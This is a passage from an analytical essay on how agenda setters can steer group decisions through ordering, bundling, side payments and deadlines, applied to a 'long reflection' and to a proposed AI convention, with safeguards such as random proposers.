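The setter's power disappears if some option would win a majority against anything the setter likes better. In a second version of the example, x beats w and z, while w beats y. The setter still likes w best but, starting from z, gets x however many rounds there are. If z were still the default in the last round, the setter would propose x, its favorite of the options that could pass. Voters therefore know they will get x if they reject every earlier proposal, so no majority will accept one that leads to w.

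In this second version, a setter who could make binding commitments would do better by announcing that w will be proposed first and y second. Voters would accept w to avoid y. Without the commitment, they would reject w because they know the setter would propose x next. Forcing an organiser to publish an agenda and stick to it can therefore help or hurt the participants. It limits the setter to x in the first version but lets the setter get w in the second.

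If a Condorcet winner exists, the problem is manipulable only when that option is also the setter's favourite. Extra rounds therefore would not help the setter who wants a ten-century wait. The assembly would move from 0 to 8 centuries, and no majority would vote to go further.

### Adding issues

The setter may be able to escape this limit by adding issues. With only one issue, the setter cannot improve on any plan between the median voter's ideal point and its own. With two, the problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more issues and Euclidean preferences, the problem is almost surely manipulable. For three issues, it is manipulable if no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in one plane, which is true with probability one when the points are scattered at random.

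The reason is closely related to Plott's condition for a stable point. For any plan that the setter wants to change, consider the flat surface that passes through it at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal point. A very small step along this surface leaves the setter almost no worse off.

If we project each voter's ideal point straight onto the surface, the plan can defeat every step along the surface only if one projected point falls exactly on the plan and the others form pairs on opposite sides of it. But then the ideal points of that one voter, one such pair and the setter would lie in one plane, which the condition rules out. So a majority must want to move in some direction along the surface. The setter proposes a small step in that direction, tilted slightly towards the setter's own ideal point, and both the setter and the majority gain.

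A setter can even gain by adding an issue on which the default is already exactly what they want. A small concession on that issue does the setter very little harm and can win votes for a change elsewhere. After enough rounds, the setter has their favourite outcome on every issue, including the one on which they conceded. In a long reflection, a setter who could make no more progress on the length of the wait and the number of galaxies to leave empty might add the legal status of AI systems to the package.

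An assembly could try to prevent this by voting on each issue separately and refusing to reopen settled ones. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a separate issue, and that person would also have some power over the agenda.

The theorem applies even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different, but the setter then needs many rounds. With strategic voters, the outcome is the same as if the setter had made its favourite improvement in each round. Each improvement has to beat the plan before it, so the limit of 2r per vote still applies. If r is 0.05, a setter whose ideal point is 10 units from the yolk's centre needs at least 100 rounds to get there from the centre. With a fixed list of proposals, the same setter could never move the plan more than 0.2 units outward.

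An agenda setter who can adapt therefore has reason to want a long process, because each extra round can increase their influence over the outcome, especially in a small chamber of delegates.

### Side payments

If the setter can also offer people money or other divisible benefits, it needs very few rounds. Suppose three voters hold 4, 3 and 3 units of a resource and the setter, who has no vote, holds none. The setter's favourite improvement is to take the 4 units from voter 1, which leaves the other two no worse off. The next is to take voter 2's share, since voter 1 now has nothing to lose and voter 3 keeps 3 units. The last is to take voter 3's share. If three rounds remain, voters 1 and 2 can foresee that they will end up with nothing whether or not the first proposal passes, so only voter 3 has a reason to resist.

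Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call distribution problems, in which people compete for something scarce and taking a little from any one person can make all the others better off. Adding transferable money to any other problem turns it into a distribution problem. The setter doesn't have to pay anyone in the end, because being able to offer payment is enough.

A higher voting threshold only delays the result. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. That is at most three rounds for any threshold up to two thirds, four for three quarters, and ten if 90 voters out of 100 must agree. The guarantee fails only if some participant has a veto, as everyone does under a unanimity rule. Greenberg's formula for the threshold that prevents cycles also requires every vote here, because dividing a resource among n voters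 and a setter is a problem with n dimensions.

This matters for MacAskill's hope for compromise through trade. If all the groups want as many galaxies as they can get, they face a distribution problem, and whoever controls the proposals can play them off against one another. The theorem's assumption fails if some groups care only about the Earth, because those groups would gain nothing by taking a galaxy from another.

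### Reflection without a deadline

The setter's power in these models comes from the last round. Voters know when it will be and that the setter will then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Without a known last round, the result can reverse.

Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, studied a permanent setter who can keep reopening a decision until no further change will pass. This freedom weakens the setter because it leads voters to protect one another. In one of their examples, a setter and two other members vote on how to divide ten dollars, in whole dollars. The default gives the setter 3 dollars and the others 3 and 4. If the setter can make only one offer, the setter takes 7, leaves the second member with 3 and gives the third nothing. The second member loses nothing by accepting.

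If the setter can make another offer, the second member refuses this one. A third member left with nothing would not block a later proposal that gave the setter all ten dollars, so the second member would lose their 3 dollars too. The second member therefore insists that the third keep at least 3. The final division is 4, 3 and 3, and the setter gains one dollar instead of four.

Ali and colleagues similarly rework their four-option example so that voting ends only when the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. If x became the default, the setter would then propose w and win, so nobody expects x to last. Since a majority prefers y to w, no majority will vote to replace y with x or w. Starting from z, the setter gets y and can go no further.

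They also show that, when there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with an open-ended process. A setter would therefore like a long process, provided everyone knows when it will stop.

*Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) examines committees that stop when discussion runs out. Anesi and Seidmann report that the EU's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. In their model, talks end once everyone entitled to make proposals has failed to change the default or has chosen not to try. This is close to a long reflection that ends when opinions stop changing. Such a stopping rule doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of their examples, a winning coalition changes the default, and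 the process ends with a policy that every member of the coalition likes less than the original default.

The protection voters give one another also depends on strong assumptions. Diermeier and Fong call the indivisibility of the dollars critical to their main results. They also assume that members respond only to the current default, not to who did what earlier. Even under these assumptions, when members are dividing a fixed sum, there are other equilibria in which the setter makes some proposals at random and eventually gets everything. These equilibria disappear if members can first vote on whether to discuss an issue at all, which suggests that participants should have the right to keep a question closed. Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, found that all equilibria in a related model with a permanent setter are essentially free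 of such randomising.

An open-ended process can also prevent changes that people want. In the four-option example, the setter and a majority both prefer x to y, but the group stays at y because the majority expects the setter to use x as a step towards w. In a long reflection, participants might likewise reject a moral argument that had convinced them because they feared what the organiser would propose next. This would protect the reflection from steering, but its conclusions would then leave out what participants had learned.

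A long reflection may be less open-ended than it looks, because nobody can reopen the question of settling a galaxy once settlers have arrived. The vote to authorise the launch is a last round, even if nobody knew its date when the reflection began.

Ali and colleagues stress that the setter regains full power even if everyone learns the end date late, as long as enough rounds remain. In a distribution problem, three rounds are enough. They add that a setter can benefit from creating a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or by tying the issue to another one that can't wait. An organiser who can both make the proposals and announce that the reflection is nearly over is therefore much more powerful than one who can only make proposals.

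One possible safeguard is to draw lots after every vote, with a small chance each time that the process ends there. Diermeier and Fong's model includes random ending of this kind, and the setter stays weak in it. The drawback is that the draw might end the reflection while a half-finished plan is the default. That would be a nuisance for a school budget, but it could be a disaster if the plan was irreversible.

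### A one-month convention

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, sketched an international convention on the intelligence explosion that combines a short deadline, bundled issues and a powerful convener. The intelligence explosion is a period in which AI might, within a few months or years, cause as much technological change as the industrial revolution did. He described the note as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue, so it is better to treat it as a test case than as a finished design.

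Under the plan, published by Forethought, a panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed an agreed threshold, using technical benchmarks as a guide. The United States, having committed in advance, would then pause frontier AI development for one month and hold a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates "to provide input". MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots" for reasons of political feasibility, though he says the precise details are crucial. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, saying that the United States wrote almost all of its charter.

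The delegates would draft a series of treaties. MacAskill's list of topics includes limits on AI development, resources in space and the oceans, new weapons of mass destruction, the protection of democracy, the rights of digital beings, and issues nobody has thought of yet. He gives three reasons for handling them together. Many of them will become urgent at about the same time. They affect one another, so separate treaties might clash. A single convention could also deal with unexpected issues as they came up.

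These are good reasons, but the bundle also easily provides the three or more dimensions that make a spatial problem manipulable. Many of the topics involve things countries could divide or trade, such as access to space resources and a share of the economic gains from AI. With side payments, an adaptable setter facing a two-thirds rule would need only three rounds, which could easily fit into a month of negotiations. The bundling would matter less if delegates voted on the treaties one at a time and could not reopen them, because the setter would have less to trade than if each new proposal could change the whole package.

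A one-month limit also creates a known last round. MacAskill allows for an extension if the delegates clearly need more time, and argues that a month's pause could lead to a longer one. The possibility of extensions could weaken the setter if nobody knew how many there would be, but it would strengthen the setter if the United States alone decided, because it could extend the talks while they were moving in its favor and announce a final session when the draft suited it.

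The expert panel would also have some power of this kind, because it would start the clock. One commenter on the forum version worried that someone might declare an intelligence explosion early because AI had met a benchmark, even though progress was not really exploding.

The convention differs from the models because states can decline treaties, whereas a voter who loses under majority rule has to live with the result. The Council of Europe's AI convention imposes legal obligations only on states that ratify it, according to a report from the think tank GPPi. Lawfare reports that Russia helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and then rejected it. MacAskill counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the more successful agreements. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving, according to the annotations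 in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

Each state therefore has a veto over its own participation, and the theorem about playing voters off against one another does not apply directly. A setter can't leave a state worse off than it would be if it stayed out. But staying out doesn't restore the situation before the talks, because the other states may sign anyway and the country with the most advanced AI may go ahead regardless.

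Romer and Rosenthal's model of a single offer probably describes these negotiations better than a model of a long series of majority votes. MacAskill assumes that the United States would be more than a month ahead of its rivals. If the talks failed and the pause ended on schedule, the United States would resume development with its lead intact. That default would be much worse for the other countries than for the convener, so they might accept a treaty they disliked to avoid it. Continuing the pause until all the participants agreed would remove this threat but give the countries that were behind a reason to delay, since every extra month would help them catch up.

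## Choosing, dividing and ordering the questions: theory of linked judgments

The delegates at MacAskill's convention would have to judge some claims, such as that digital beings can suffer, before they could write a treaty on those beings' rights. Participants in a long reflection would have to judge many more. Such judgments are logically linked, because anyone who accepts certain claims must also accept what follows from them. But a group that decides each claim by majority vote can accept several claims and reject what follows from them, even if every member is consistent.

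Suppose three delegates agree that humanity should settle other galaxies if and only if two premises hold: new happy lives make the world better, and the settlers would be happy.

| | Do new happy lives make the world better? | Would the settlers be happy? | Should humanity settle the galaxies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegate 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Delegate 3 | No | Yes | No |
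| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the organiser asks only about the premises, each wins by two votes to one and settlement follows, but if the organiser asks only about the conclusion, settlement loses by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same problem in courts in 1986.

The organiser could also have the assembly vote first on whether new happy lives make the world better, and then on settlement. If it says yes to the first and no to the second, it can stay consistent only by declaring that the settlers would be unhappy, which two of the three delegates don't believe. The choice of questions can therefore determine what an assembly officially believes as well as what it does.

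### When earlier verdicts bind later ones

The philosopher Christian List built a general model of this problem in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004. In the model, a group takes up claims one at a time. If its earlier verdicts already imply an answer, the group adopts that answer. Otherwise it follows its initial view, such as the majority view. List calls this rule "priority to the past" and thinks it is most plausible where the law requires respect for precedent, or where reversing a decision would be too expensive or do too much damage to the group's credibility.

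In one of his examples, a government of three members is considering more spending on education, health and defence. The members agree that the government can afford two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three. Nobody wants higher taxes, but each member wants a different pair of increases, so each increase has a majority. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, approves the increases for education and health, and then has to refuse the one for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three increases and has to raise taxes against the wishes of every member.

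List proved that reordering the questions can reverse the verdict on a claim if and only if some of the group's initial views imply the claim and others imply its opposite. He also proved that no voting method can always prevent this if it treats all participants equally, reaches a verdict on every claim and lets each participant hold any consistent set of opinions.

Agreeing on the order in advance stops the agenda setter from changing it later, but participants can still gain by misreporting their views. Suppose the government votes on taxes first and defence last. The member who wants more for health and defence, and cares most about defence, can vote against the health increase so that it fails and leaves room for defence. List found that under majority rule, nobody can gain by misreporting their views in this way when no reordering would change the result.

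A unanimity rule makes the order irrelevant, but gives no verdict wherever anyone disagrees. A high enough supermajority rule at least prevents two orders from giving opposite verdicts. List showed that for m separate claims, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the votes is enough, the same formula as Greenberg's for separate options. With 100 claims, that means more than 99%.

The order also stops mattering if people's disagreements have enough structure. Suppose the participants can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of participants, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every claim, and that person's views are consistent. The three delegates can't form such a line. Delegate 1 would have to stand at one end, as the only one who accepts the conclusion, but then the delegates at both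 ends would accept one of the premises while the delegate in the middle rejected it. Deliberation might help by leading people to see their disagreements along one shared dimension, though whether it does would have to be tested with evidence from real assemblies.

### How far the order can change the result

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, showed exactly which results a setter can reach by reordering majority votes when earlier verdicts bind. A consistent set of verdicts is reachable unless another consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same claims and at least one more. The setter in the galaxy example can reach any of the three delegates' positions. No order leads to the remaining consistent position, which rejects both premises and the conclusion. That position agrees with the majority only about the conclusion, while delegate 2's position also agrees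 with the majority about the first premise.

A setter can reverse a majority verdict only if that verdict belongs to a minimal contradiction, which is a set of majority verdicts that can't all be true, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. An assembly could check for such contradictions by holding a straw poll on every claim on its list before any binding vote. If the majority answers are consistent, no voting order can change them, provided people vote the same way later. Otherwise, the verdicts at risk are those in a minimal contradiction.

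Nehring and colleagues also showed that the order is irrelevant for every possible electorate only if each minimal contradiction involves just two claims. A list of waiting-time thresholds meets this condition, because its only minimal contradictions are pairs such as "wait at least 1,000 years" and "wait less than 100 years". This is the one-dimensional case again, in which the median voter wins under any agenda.

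Larger contradictions don't always give the setter much power. Suppose three delegates are dividing 100 galaxies between settlement, wilderness and a reserve for later generations. Their preferred divisions are 40–40–20, 40–30–30 and 20–40–40. The medians are 40 for settlement, 40 for wilderness and 30 for the reserve, a total of 110. By choosing the order, the setter decides which uses lose the extra 10 galaxies, but can't give any use more than its median. Ranking options is more dangerous, because a slight inconsistency in the majority's views can let the setter reverse any comparison. Nehring and colleagues compare this to McKelvey's chaos theorem.

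The government's tax rise shows that a bad order can overrule even a unanimous opinion. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, proved that this can happen only if some minimal contradiction involves at least four claims. When two majority verdicts imply a third claim, at least one person belongs to both majorities and so accepts the third claim too, but three majorities need not share a member, so their verdicts can imply a claim that everyone rejects. For some problems, including ranking any number of options, an assembly can choose an order that always protects unanimous opinions, but other problems have no such order.

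An assembly could avoid choosing an order by considering all the claims together and adopting the consistent position with the most total support. It would then have to decide how much weight to give each question. In the galaxy example, each delegate's position has five of nine possible votes if the questions count equally. Giving one question slightly less weight breaks the tie, and the majority on that question loses. More generally, a setter who chooses the weights can reach any result that choosing the order would allow.

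### Adding, removing and regrouping claims

An organiser who chooses which claims a group judges may not need to control their order. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2013) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. Different majorities say yes to each, and together their answers imply that prices will rise.

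The trick works because the chair left the original question off the list. If it had been included, a majority would still have said no, and the board would have noticed the contradiction. An assembly can partly protect itself by insisting on a direct vote on any important conclusion, but it would still have to decide which of the conflicting verdicts to give up.

An organiser can also regroup the same claims. Suppose the three delegates vote on four combinations of their two premises: both are true, only the first is true, only the second is true, or neither is true. Each of the first three combinations matches only one delegate's view, so each loses by two votes to one. If these verdicts are binding, the assembly must accept the fourth, because one of the four must be correct. It has then rejected both premises, although no delegate rejects both and a majority would have accepted each one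 separately.

Dietrich asked what a voting method needs to prevent an organiser from reversing the verdict on one claim by adding or removing others. He assumed at least three participants, who could hold any consistent combination of views, and required the group's verdicts to be complete and consistent. To prevent such reversals, the method must base its verdict on each claim only on what people think about that claim. Majority voting does this but can produce inconsistent verdicts.

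When there is more than one question, a method can extend this protection to verdicts that the group's answers merely imply, as in the central bank example, only if it always follows the same person or always gives the same answers regardless of what anyone thinks.

Dietrich also considered a weaker form of protection, which covers implied verdicts only when everyone agrees with them. A method can provide this by adopting one participant's complete set of views, even if it chooses a different participant each time. But a method that also prevents the organiser from reversing explicit verdicts by changing the list, and adopts any complete set of views that everyone shares, again has to follow one fixed person on most agendas. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and "nested" agendas, in which the claims form a chain, each implying the next. The thresholds for how long to wait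 are nested, but most of the questions in a long reflection would not be.

### Dividing the question

An assembly choosing a plan with several parts can limit the setter's power by voting on one part at a time and banning packages. Gerald Kramer analysed such voting in 1972, and Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, showed how it can produce a stable result where McKelvey's theorem would otherwise apply. If each person has single-peaked preferences on each issue, the median voter's favourite wins each vote.

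Voters A, B and C have ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), where the first number is the level of settlement and the second is the level of central control. The medians are 3 for settlement and 0 for control, so the assembly chooses (3, 0) when it votes on each issue separately. The order of the votes doesn't matter, because what each voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on the other. This result lasts only while proposals that change both levels at once are banned, since A and C would both prefer (0.6, 1.2).

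Whoever defines the issues can still change the result. Suppose the organiser asks first about the project's size (settlement plus control) and then about its balance (settlement minus control). The voters' ideal sizes are 0, 6 and 9, and their ideal balances are 0, 6 and −3. The medians are a size of 6 and a balance of 0, which give the plan (3, 3). The assembly has raised central control from 0 to 3, although two of the three voters want it at 0 and nobody's preferences have changed.

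Geometrically, the organiser has turned the map's axes by 45 degrees. If A could define the issues, A would turn the original axes by about 15 degrees, so that each question mixed in a little of the other issue. The result would be about (1.7, 1.1), roughly 2.1 units from A's ideal point instead of 3. No other pair of perpendicular axes would bring it closer. A could get exactly what it wanted when it controlled a series of votes on whole plans, so dividing the question reduces the setter's power here.

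Dividing questions works less well when people's preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another. A delegate might favour strong central control only if there will be many settlers. If the vote on control comes first, that delegate has to guess how the next vote will go, and the order of the issues can change the result. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, by Xia, Conitzer and Lang, models such voting as a game among perfectly rational people who know one another's preferences, but delegates in a long reflection would rarely know that much about each other.

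### One person reflecting alone

The same problems can arise when one person reasons alone. List imagines someone who is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. They are also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime, and that it would be justifiable if it did. This person can reason validly at every step and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on where they start. They will conclude that national service is unjustifiable if they start with freedom, but if they start with crime they will conclude that it is justifiable and then have to give up the claim about freedom.

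An individual can avoid this by noticing the conflict and making their beliefs consistent before drawing conclusions. People often don't, and experiments have found order effects in moral judgments. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to framing effects, in which the way a problem is presented changes a person's choice. It treats the person as considering several background claims before judging the main one.

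Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, suggest that a person may make choices as if several perspectives were voting in their head, each with its own ideal point. The person prefers whichever option is closer to most of these points. As with a group, their preferences can be circular, but only among options that are nearly equally far from the centre of their views, and the size of the yolk of their ideal points determines how much those distances can differ.

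Feld and Grofman expect this yolk to be small for most people, which would limit how far an adviser could lead them by choosing the order of comparisons. Someone torn between very different moral theories could be led further. If the three corners of the triangle were one person's perspectives, an adviser could lead that person from the compromise at (3, 2) to the pure form of any one perspective in two comparisons.

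In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value, perhaps after learning all the facts and thinking for as long as necessary. He worries that there may be many such versions. Reading one novel or having one experience before another might lead to very different values, even if you eventually read and experience everything. If there is no independent truth about value, nothing outside the process can show which order was right.

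On this view, an organiser who chose the route would help determine what is valuable for the participants, as well as influence their beliefs about it. Asking participants afterwards whether they approve of the process would be a weak safeguard because, as Carlsmith points out, even brainwashing could leave its victims convinced that it had helped them see the truth.

He still sees some use in idealised reflection. Different routes might converge, or at least agree in rejecting some options. He would treat the different idealised selves as advisers and let the person who exists now decide how far to trust them. An organiser could apply this idea by having separate groups consider the same questions in different orders. Conclusions that all the groups reached would be less likely to depend on the order, but they might still depend on the organiser's choice of questions and evidence.

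### Should good reasons win in any order?

A natural objection is that these models leave out the purpose of reflection. If an early verdict leads to an absurd conclusion, thoughtful people will go back and change it. A good reason is equally good whether people hear it first or last, so they should accept it in the end.

This reply is strongest against the rule that earlier verdicts bind later ones. A long reflection has no obvious need for such a rule, since its purpose is to let people change their minds. But letting the group revise earlier verdicts does not by itself stop the setter from steering the result. List mentions the opposite rule, "priority to the present", under which the group accepts its initial view on the newest question and revises older verdicts to fit. In the galaxy example, the majority view on whichever question comes last would then stand. The setter could still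 choose the result by choosing the order, but would have to put the most important question last.

Letting delegates return to earlier questions without limit removes that advantage too, but the assembly may never reach a final position. Suppose the three delegates accept both premises and settlement. A majority objects to settlement, so they reject it and drop the second premise to stay consistent. A majority then wants the second premise back. Whatever consistent position they adopt, a majority will disagree with at least one part of it. If nobody's opinion changes, the result depends on when the organiser ends the debate.

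For good reasons to decide the outcome regardless of the order of the questions, participants must also change their own views when they discover a conflict. They must all eventually hear the same arguments, and the weight they give an argument must not depend on when they heard it. The reasons must also favour one answer strongly enough to make the majority's verdicts consistent. For example, if delegate 2 learned that the settlers would almost certainly be happy, a majority would support both premises and settlement, and the order would no longer matter.

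Someone who believes that moral truth exists and that people can find it has some reason to expect this kind of agreement on moral questions too. On the view Carlsmith examines, agreement is possible but not guaranteed. Either way, participants need time to reopen the relevant questions before they do anything irreversible.

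## Drawing the agenda setter by lot or rotating the role: what theory predicts

If control of the agenda gives an organiser power over the result, one remedy is to leave that control to chance or share it. An assembly could draw the order of the options by lot, draw a new proposer by lot before each round of voting, or pass the right to propose around its members in a fixed rotation. It could also collect votes and then draw the winning option by lot, giving more popular options a better chance. Depending on the kind of dispute, the same method can protect participants or give nearly everything to one of them.

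### A random order of options

In the three blocs' dispute, majorities preferred happy lives to untouched galaxies, untouched galaxies to a division, and a division to happy lives. Each of the three possible agendas led to a different winner, so if the assembly draws one by lot, each option has a one-in-three chance of winning.

Drawing the agenda setter by lot is fair beforehand, because every bloc has the same chance of getting its first, second or third choice. Afterwards the result looks arbitrary. If the draw leads to outcome a, blocs 2 and 3 would both prefer c, and only the draw prevents them from having it. Repeating the process would give a different outcome two times out of three. People may accept that when choosing where to hold the next meeting, but it is a poor basis for an irreversible decision about the galaxies.

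If one option would beat every other head to head (a Condorcet winner), a series of head-to-head votes selects it in any order, so the order need not be drawn by lot. Order can matter under the successive procedure, which many parliaments use. It puts the options to a yes-or-no vote one at a time and stops at the first to win a majority. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) notes that if people vote sincerely, a Condorcet winner is sure to win only from one of the last two positions. With ten options in random order, it has a one-in-five chance of being in one of those positions, although it may also win from an earlier one. The same paper shows that a computer can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, if one exists. Randomising the order at least prevents an organiser from choosing such an order deliberately.

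A random order also prevents an organiser from choosing a good one. The government with four budget questions ended up with an unwanted tax rise only if it voted on taxes last. A random order would put taxes last one time in four, whereas a well-meaning chair could avoid the tax rise by putting taxes first.

### Random proposers on a single issue

The best result for drawing lots concerns the choice of proposer. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2026) studies an assembly that starts with a default option and holds at least two rounds of voting. In each round, a participant drawn by lot proposes an alternative, and a majority vote decides whether it replaces the default. The option left after the last round takes effect. Everyone knows the number of rounds in advance, but nobody knows who will propose next.

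Suppose the assembly is choosing how long to wait before anyone may settle another galaxy. Opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 10 centuries, so the median participant wants 5. The default is 0, there are two rounds, and the first proposer drawn by lot wants 10. If there were only one round, this person could get the full 10, as the setter does in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Asking for 10 is risky when a second proposer is still to come, because the last proposer can move the outcome anywhere between the current default and its mirror image on the other side of the median, 5. The closer the default is to 5, the smaller this range is.

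| Winner of the first round | Possible final waits | Average distance from 10 | Average squared distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 centuries | 5 only | 5 | 25 |
| 7 centuries | 3 to 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| 10 centuries | 0 to 10 | 5 | 33.3 |

The average distance is the same in every row, but the risk differs. Gersbach and Valkanova assume that a participant's loss grows with the square of the distance, so being 10 centuries away from one's ideal is four times as bad as being 5 away. The first proposer therefore does best by proposing 5, even though they want 10. A majority accepts it, and the last proposer can't replace it. Someone who wanted no wait would make the same proposal for the same reason.

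The result depends on people disliking this risk. In the example, someone whose loss grew in proportion to distance would be indifferent between the three rows. Gersbach and Valkanova note that the flatter the losses are, the more symmetric opinion has to be, and in the limit the mean and the median must coincide.

With squared losses, two rounds are always enough if the mean and median are close together relative to the spread of opinion, or if either the starting default or the first proposer is not extreme. The difficult case is a lopsided electorate. If most people want to wait about 9 centuries and a few want almost no wait, those few dislike waiting 9 centuries nearly as much as waiting 10, so they have little to lose by proposing their own favourite and hoping that the lot picks another of them next.

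Even then, the procedure fails to end at the median only if the default starts within that extreme group's range and every proposer before the last round comes from the group. The group contains less than half of the participants, because it lies entirely on one side of the median. With T rounds, the chance of ending at the median is therefore at least 1 − (1/2)^(T−1).

| Rounds (T) | Minimum chance of the median's favourite | Chance if one person in ten is in the extreme group |
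|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 99% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 99.99% |
| 6 | 96.875% | 99.999% |

Gersbach and Valkanova describe the minimum as independent of the distribution of opinion, though their theorem relies on two technical conditions that limit how lopsided opinion can be. Within those limits, the procedure works equally well with sincere and strategic voters. Extra rounds make the median's favourite more likely to win under this procedure, whereas a single setter who can adapt gains from a longer process with a known end.

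The result depends on restrictive assumptions, however: there is one issue, preferences are single-peaked, everyone knows how opinion is distributed, and the electorate is so large that one person's proposal reveals nothing about that distribution. Gersbach and Valkanova expect the pull towards the middle to hold approximately even when people are unsure where the median is. In a small chamber of delegates, proposals and votes would also signal how opinion is distributed, so the exact result may not hold.

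They leave majority cycles to future work. In the example of the three blocs, suppose there is one round, the default is a, and a lot picks the proposer. Bloc 1 would keep a. Bloc 3 would propose c, which beats a. Bloc 2 would also propose c, because its favourite, b, would lose to a. So c wins with a chance of two thirds, a survives with a chance of one third, and b has no chance. An organiser who wants c can therefore improve its odds by making a the default. A second round gives every option some chance, but the chances still depend on the default.

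### Something to divide

Choosing proposers at random also does much less for equality when the participants are dividing something valuable. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) sets out the standard model. In the three-member version, the members have one unit of a resource to divide. They draw lots to decide who proposes a division, and each has a one-in-three chance. If at least two members vote for the proposal, it takes effect and the talks end. Otherwise, they draw lots again. A share received in the next round is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now.

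The three members are in the same position before each draw, so each expects a third of the total on average. A third in the next round is worth δ/3 today, so a member will accept any offer of at least δ/3. The proposer needs only one other vote, so they give δ/3 to one colleague and nothing to the other, and keep 1 − δ/3. If δ is 0.9, the division is 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Even if δ is close to 1, meaning that delay barely reduces the value of a share, the proposer still keeps about two thirds.

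*Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) gives the first proposer's share as 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n) for any odd number of members n, which is always more than half. In an assembly of 101 patient members, the proposer keeps about 50.5%, fifty others get about 1% each, and the other fifty get nothing. As with the random order of options, members have equal chances beforehand but end up with very unequal shares.

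In Baron and Ferejohn's model, bargaining ends with the first agreement. A long reflection would also have to make some decisions repeatedly, such as how to divide each year's research money. *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (Kalandrakis 2004) models this situation. Each period, one of three members, drawn by lot, proposes how to divide a new dollar. If the proposal fails, last period's division applies again. Eventually, each period's proposer takes the whole dollar.

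To see why, suppose last period's division was 60 cents, 40 cents and nothing. If the lot picks either of the first two members, that member can propose to keep the whole dollar, and the third member, who would get nothing under the default anyway, votes yes. From then on two members have nothing, so whoever the lot picks can always get a second vote for free. If the lot picks the third member instead, the process stays at the same stage for another period. In the 2001 draft, Kalandrakis calculated that it takes at most two and a half periods on average before the proposer takes everything.

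Kalandrakis (2007), in *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, extended the result to committees of five or more. In these committees, the proposer takes everything in every period except possibly the first two. This holds however patient the members are, and even if some are more likely than others to be drawn as proposer.

Members of these committees have the same reason to fear the next proposer as Gersbach and Valkanova's participants do. Someone who pushes through an unequal division today lets a rival win votes tomorrow with smaller offers. But on a single issue, a cautious proposer can propose the median member's favourite option, which no later proposer can overturn. No division of a dollar is safe in this way, because some majority can always gain by taking a share from someone else. The proposer therefore takes as much as they can, since moderation today gives little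 protection tomorrow.

This equilibrium breaks down if people value their first few cents much more than their last few, particularly in a small committee. It also requires members to respond only to the current default, not to who treated whom fairly in the past. If the lot gives everyone the same chance each year, the shares even out over many years. That would help with a research budget, but not with a final division of the galaxies, which happens only once.

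Many disputes in a long reflection would involve several moral or political issues and not just how to divide shares, and the evidence for these is more encouraging. Kalandrakis describes numerical work by Baron and Herron on three legislators and two issues, in which outcomes moved towards the centre as members became more patient and the process longer. He also reports a 1984 model by Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel in which short-sighted voters consider proposals drawn at random from those that can beat the current plan. Most outcomes stayed near the middle, even though McKelvey's theorem implies that votes could lead anywhere in such a setting.

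The default still matters a good deal in such disputes. Suppose voters A, B and C have ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 6), and a lot picks one of them to make a single final proposal. If the default is the compromise at (3, 2), the best A can get is about (2.4, 0), because B would reject anything further from B's ideal than the default is. B can likewise get no closer than about 2.4 units to their own ideal, and C no closer than about 3.1. If the default is instead the remote plan at (−4.4, 8.0), which all three dislike, whoever the lot picks can pass their own ideal point.

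### Taking turns

A fixed rotation seems even fairer than drawing lots because everyone is sure of a turn, but its weakness is that everyone knows whose turn comes next.

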